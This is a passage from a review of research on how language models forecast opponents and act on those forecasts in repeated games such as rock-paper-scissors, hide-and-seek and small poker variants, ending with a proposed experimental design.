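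Against a one-move bot, Llama-2 70B Chat did only slightly better than a player choosing at random, who would lose 1 point a round. Forecasting errors account for little of its loss. Its forecasts were wrong 7.9% of the time, and a reply to a wrong forecast either draws or loses, scoring 1 or 2 points less than a win. At an average of 1.5 points per error, that gives the 0.119 points a round in the table. The model lost the other 0.74 points a round by not playing the move that would beat the one it forecast.

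Predicting the next move after a long run of Rocks is close to what a language model was first trained to do, which is continue a text. Choosing Paper in response takes a further step. Llama-2 70B without chat training fits this explanation, because it forecast better (96.8%) but played worse, losing 0.971 a round.

Riemer and colleagues also removed the need to forecast by telling a newer model, Llama-3 70B, which move the bot was about to make. The model still lost 0.238 points a round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. Removing the payoffs from that second prompt reduced the loss to 0.103. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt that contained both the history and the payoff rules.

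The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly against the one-move bots but predicted their moves correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and ask whether training a model to reason can damage its ability to predict. The result is less puzzling if the model chose moves the way a generic online learner does. Such a learner can keep playing Paper because Paper keeps winning, without predicting that the opponent will play Rock. The simple learning program in the table also chooses moves from stored payoffs, and its forecasts come from a separate count that has no effect on its play.

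The same model did hardly better than random play against a tit-for-tat-style opponent, while the simple learner lost only 0.224 points a round.

### Predicting first can help even when the prediction is wrong

The GPT-4 result suggests that a prediction helps because it is correct and the model then uses it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found gains that this cannot explain. Their models played the employee in 150 rounds of the inspection game, in which the employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate how the employee would react to it.

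| Model | Average payoff, plain prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half, although its predictions were wrong more often than right. Among the eight groups of people and models, those that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.74. A program that anticipates its opponent does well against a player who repeats the same choice, so the models may have earned more simply by becoming harder to predict.

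GPT-5 averaged 26.6 with the plain prompt, about the same as the 67 people who played. Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs that reasoned to different depths. It outscored the 184 people who played the same programs, though they had only three seconds for each move. Models fitted to GPT-5's choices suggest that it reasoned more deeply against the deeper opponents. This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted, but weaker evidence of how it did so, since several learning rules can often fit the same choices.

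Predicting the opponent's move before choosing one does not always help. In hide-and-seek, Xie and colleagues compared models that gave only a move with models that first named the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply. Against one program, the longer answer raised GPT-5.4's score as a hider by 9 points over a 50-round match. Its 1.7-point gain as a seeker could easily be chance. For an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, the longer answer lowered the score against a win-stay, lose-shift bot by 27 points as a seeker and 32 as a hider. The older model's runs also differed in other ways, including some of the wording, but these drops are very large.

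### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used opponents whose beliefs they could read directly. Three were 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM, from the same family of programs that Devaine and colleagues used with people. A higher number means deeper reasoning about the player. The other opponents were a biased random player, a program that learned from its rewards, and a program that played win-stay, lose-shift.

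Before every round, the experimenters knew both the probability that each of the three ToM programs gave to the player's next move (the program's belief) and the probability of the program's own next move. A model's forecast estimates the second probability. Each model played 20 live matches of 50 rounds in each condition, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 recorded decisions, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move, raised its average score per match against 2-ToM from −13.5 to 2.3 as a seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as a hider. Its share of rounds won rose from about 36% to about 50%. The model went from being easy to exploit to roughly breaking even, but it could have done this without learning anything about 2-ToM, because a player who tossed a coin in every round would also average zero.

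The model's forecasts suggest that it had not learned much about its opponents. Xie and colleagues tested a second version, trained to state the opponent's strategy and next move as well as its own move, on six recorded ten-round matches. This version had also improved in live play. Its mean squared error in predicting the opponent's next move was 0.131, better than the 0.168 before training but far worse than the 0.052 from a constant guess. Its error in estimating the opponent's beliefs was 0.016, compared with 0.011 from a constant guess.

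A model can also act on its forecasts almost every time and gain nothing. In another run, the researchers rewarded the same small model for accurate probabilities and for making each part of its answer follow from the previous part. After training, each part followed from the previous one more than 99% of the time. But the model's forecast error in new matches was 0.117, compared with 0.078 for a constant guess, and it lost an average of 4.4 points a match. Its forecasts tended to be low when the true probability was high.

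Training on the probabilities alone worked much better, but mainly when the model knew which program it was facing. When the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, training reduced the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On a new set of matches, removing those details raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training with the details left out of half the examples, the error when forecasting from match history alone fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model whose further training always included them. Forecasts of 1-ToM and 2-ToM improved, but forecasts of 0-ToM got worse. Xie and colleagues have not tested whether these better forecasts lead to better play.

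### Giving GPT-5.4 the right belief

In a pilot with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best reply to its stated prediction every time, in all three answer formats. Qwen2.5-7B, before any training, named the best reply to its own prediction in 96% of decisions as a hider but only 39% as a seeker. In both roles, it tended to pick the option it had not predicted, which is correct for a hider and wrong for a seeker. A tester who used only the hider's role would have concluded that the model could use its predictions.

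Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 forecast and choose with different beliefs in the prompt to find out what it was missing. They used the same 54 decisions from six recorded matches each time. The belief was either GPT-5.4's own earlier estimate, the opponent program's true belief, or a shuffled belief taken from another match.

GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. With the true beliefs, its forecast error also fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and its expected payoff rose by 0.19 points a round (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27).

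The shuffled beliefs test whether any number in that place would have helped, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to the opponent's point of view. GPT-5.4 earned 0.30 points a round less with shuffled beliefs than with true ones, and about 0.11 less than with its own estimates, so it was responding to the content of the belief. Comparing true beliefs with its own estimates gives a better guide to what it lacked, because the gap between true and shuffled beliefs also includes the harm done by wrong beliefs, much as a record of the wrong opponent would do harm in poker.

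Using a correct belief is easy in this game, though, because the best move in either role is the one the opponent does not expect. If a hider expects you to look left, it will hide on the right, so you should look right. If a seeker expects you to hide on the left, it will look left, so you should hide on the right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could produce the result. So the 96.3% shows that GPT-5.4 can take one step from a belief to a move, but not that it can follow an opponent's changing beliefs.

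GPT-5.4 was much worse at inferring those beliefs from the history. In a larger set of 24 matches, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 of a constant guess. The reports could still be useful, because the opponents' beliefs were usually within about 0.1 of one half. A report of 0.8 when the truth was 0.6 would have four times the error of the constant guess but still point to the right move. The 66.7% agreement suggests that GPT-5.4's estimates did often point the right way.

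Asking GPT-5.4 for the opponent's belief did not clearly improve its forecasts either. Its forecast error was 0.064 when it gave only a forecast and 0.059 when it also reported a belief, a difference well within chance. A predictor trained on other matches against the same programs had an error of only 0.019 from the same histories. The moves therefore contained plenty of information for a predictor that already knew this family of opponents, but GPT-5.4 did not have that knowledge.

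When the prompt contained the program's exact rules and starting values, GPT-5.4 updated the numbers itself from round to round and gave a move probability within 0.001 of the true one in 52 of 54 cases, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

Xie and colleagues note limits to these results. The game has only two moves, so very different beliefs and simple reactive rules often lead to the same choice. The test with supplied beliefs used six short matches with recorded histories, so the model's choices could not affect what the opponent did next.

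They call for tasks in which opponents look the same to a player who goes by recent moves and payoffs, but a player who tracks beliefs would choose differently. For example, two hiders might each have hidden on the left in seven of the last ten rounds, so that looking left has worked equally well against both. One hides on the left 70% of the time regardless of what the seeker does. The other predicts the seeker, and earlier rounds have shown that it moves away from a side once the seeker has looked there several times in a row. After three looks to the left, a player who goes by payoffs would look left again against both hiders, while one who tracked the second hider's expectations would look right against it.

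### Beliefs about hidden cards

In poker, a belief is usually about the opponent's cards. Kingston and colleagues asked three language models to state a belief at every decision in five small games, which were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and a hidden-information version of the board game Hex. The models were versions of Qwen, OLMo and Mistral with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They played against four opponents: a bot that always bets, a program trained by self-play, an equilibrium strategy, and a program designed to play the best response to an equilibrium player.

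A model's move can only follow from its beliefs if the move varies. The researchers looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which an equilibrium player would vary its action with what it could see. In 10 of them, the model never did. For example, in Kuhn poker, OLMo made the same choice whatever card it held, as long as the legal moves were the same. If the move such a model always makes happens to fit its stated belief, that isn't evidence that it acted on the belief.

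Much of this came from making the models always give their most likely answer. With a little randomness, OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker did depend on its card.

Outside the combinations in which the model mostly ignored what it could see, Qwen's moves fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The chance level matters because a random move is a best reply about half the time in Kuhn poker but about one time in eight in Liar's Dice.

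The models' beliefs were inaccurate. Kingston and colleagues measured how much probability a model would have to move to match the correct belief about an equilibrium opponent. The three models were off by 25% to 29% on average. A player who stated the odds from the deal and never updated them would have been off by only 17% to 18%. Most of that player's advantage came from the first decision of a hand, when there was little to update on. At later decisions, the models were about as accurate as that player, or slightly more so.

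However, this score can penalise a player for modelling the opponent correctly. Suppose you hold the queen in Kuhn poker and the first player bets. In any equilibrium where the first player sometimes bets, it bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so you should think the king 75% likely. Against the bot that always bets, a bet gives no information about its card, so the right answer is 50%. A model that had worked out the bot's rule and answered 50% would be marked wrong by 25 percentage points.

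When the models could see earlier hands, their stated beliefs moved slightly further from the equilibrium answer, and the fit between belief and move showed no lasting change. Their winnings did not show whether they had adapted. On the researchers' measure of adaptation, 28 of 30 results were indeterminate, and the other two came from models that repeated one policy. We can conclude little about the models from this, because the measure failed to detect most of the learning by the reference program, which built up its opponent model as it played.

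### One question or two?

Kingston and colleagues asked for the move and the belief in separate prompts. The belief question came second and did not include the move, so the model could not make up a belief to justify its move. But the belief prompt assumed an opponent who could not be exploited, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A mismatch between move and belief could mean that the model ignored its belief, or that the two prompts led it to imagine different opponents.

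Asking for the forecast and the move in one answer avoids this problem but creates another. The model gives its forecast first and may base its move on it, so a match between them doesn't show that the model makes such forecasts when nobody asks. Asking for a forecast can also change how a model plays, as it did for GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B. Models' written explanations in the prisoner's dilemma raise the same doubt.

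An experimenter can use both approaches on the same recorded histories. One copy of the model chooses a move without any mention of forecasts. A second copy, given the same description of the opponent, only makes a forecast, and a third makes a forecast and then chooses a move. If the first copy's moves are usually the best replies to the second copy's forecasts, the model probably relies on something like those forecasts in ordinary play. If only the third copy's moves are usually the best replies to the forecasts, asking for a forecast produced the connection. In some histories, the forecast and the recent payoffs should favour different moves. Otherwise, a model that repeats whatever has been winning would also appear to act on its forecasts.
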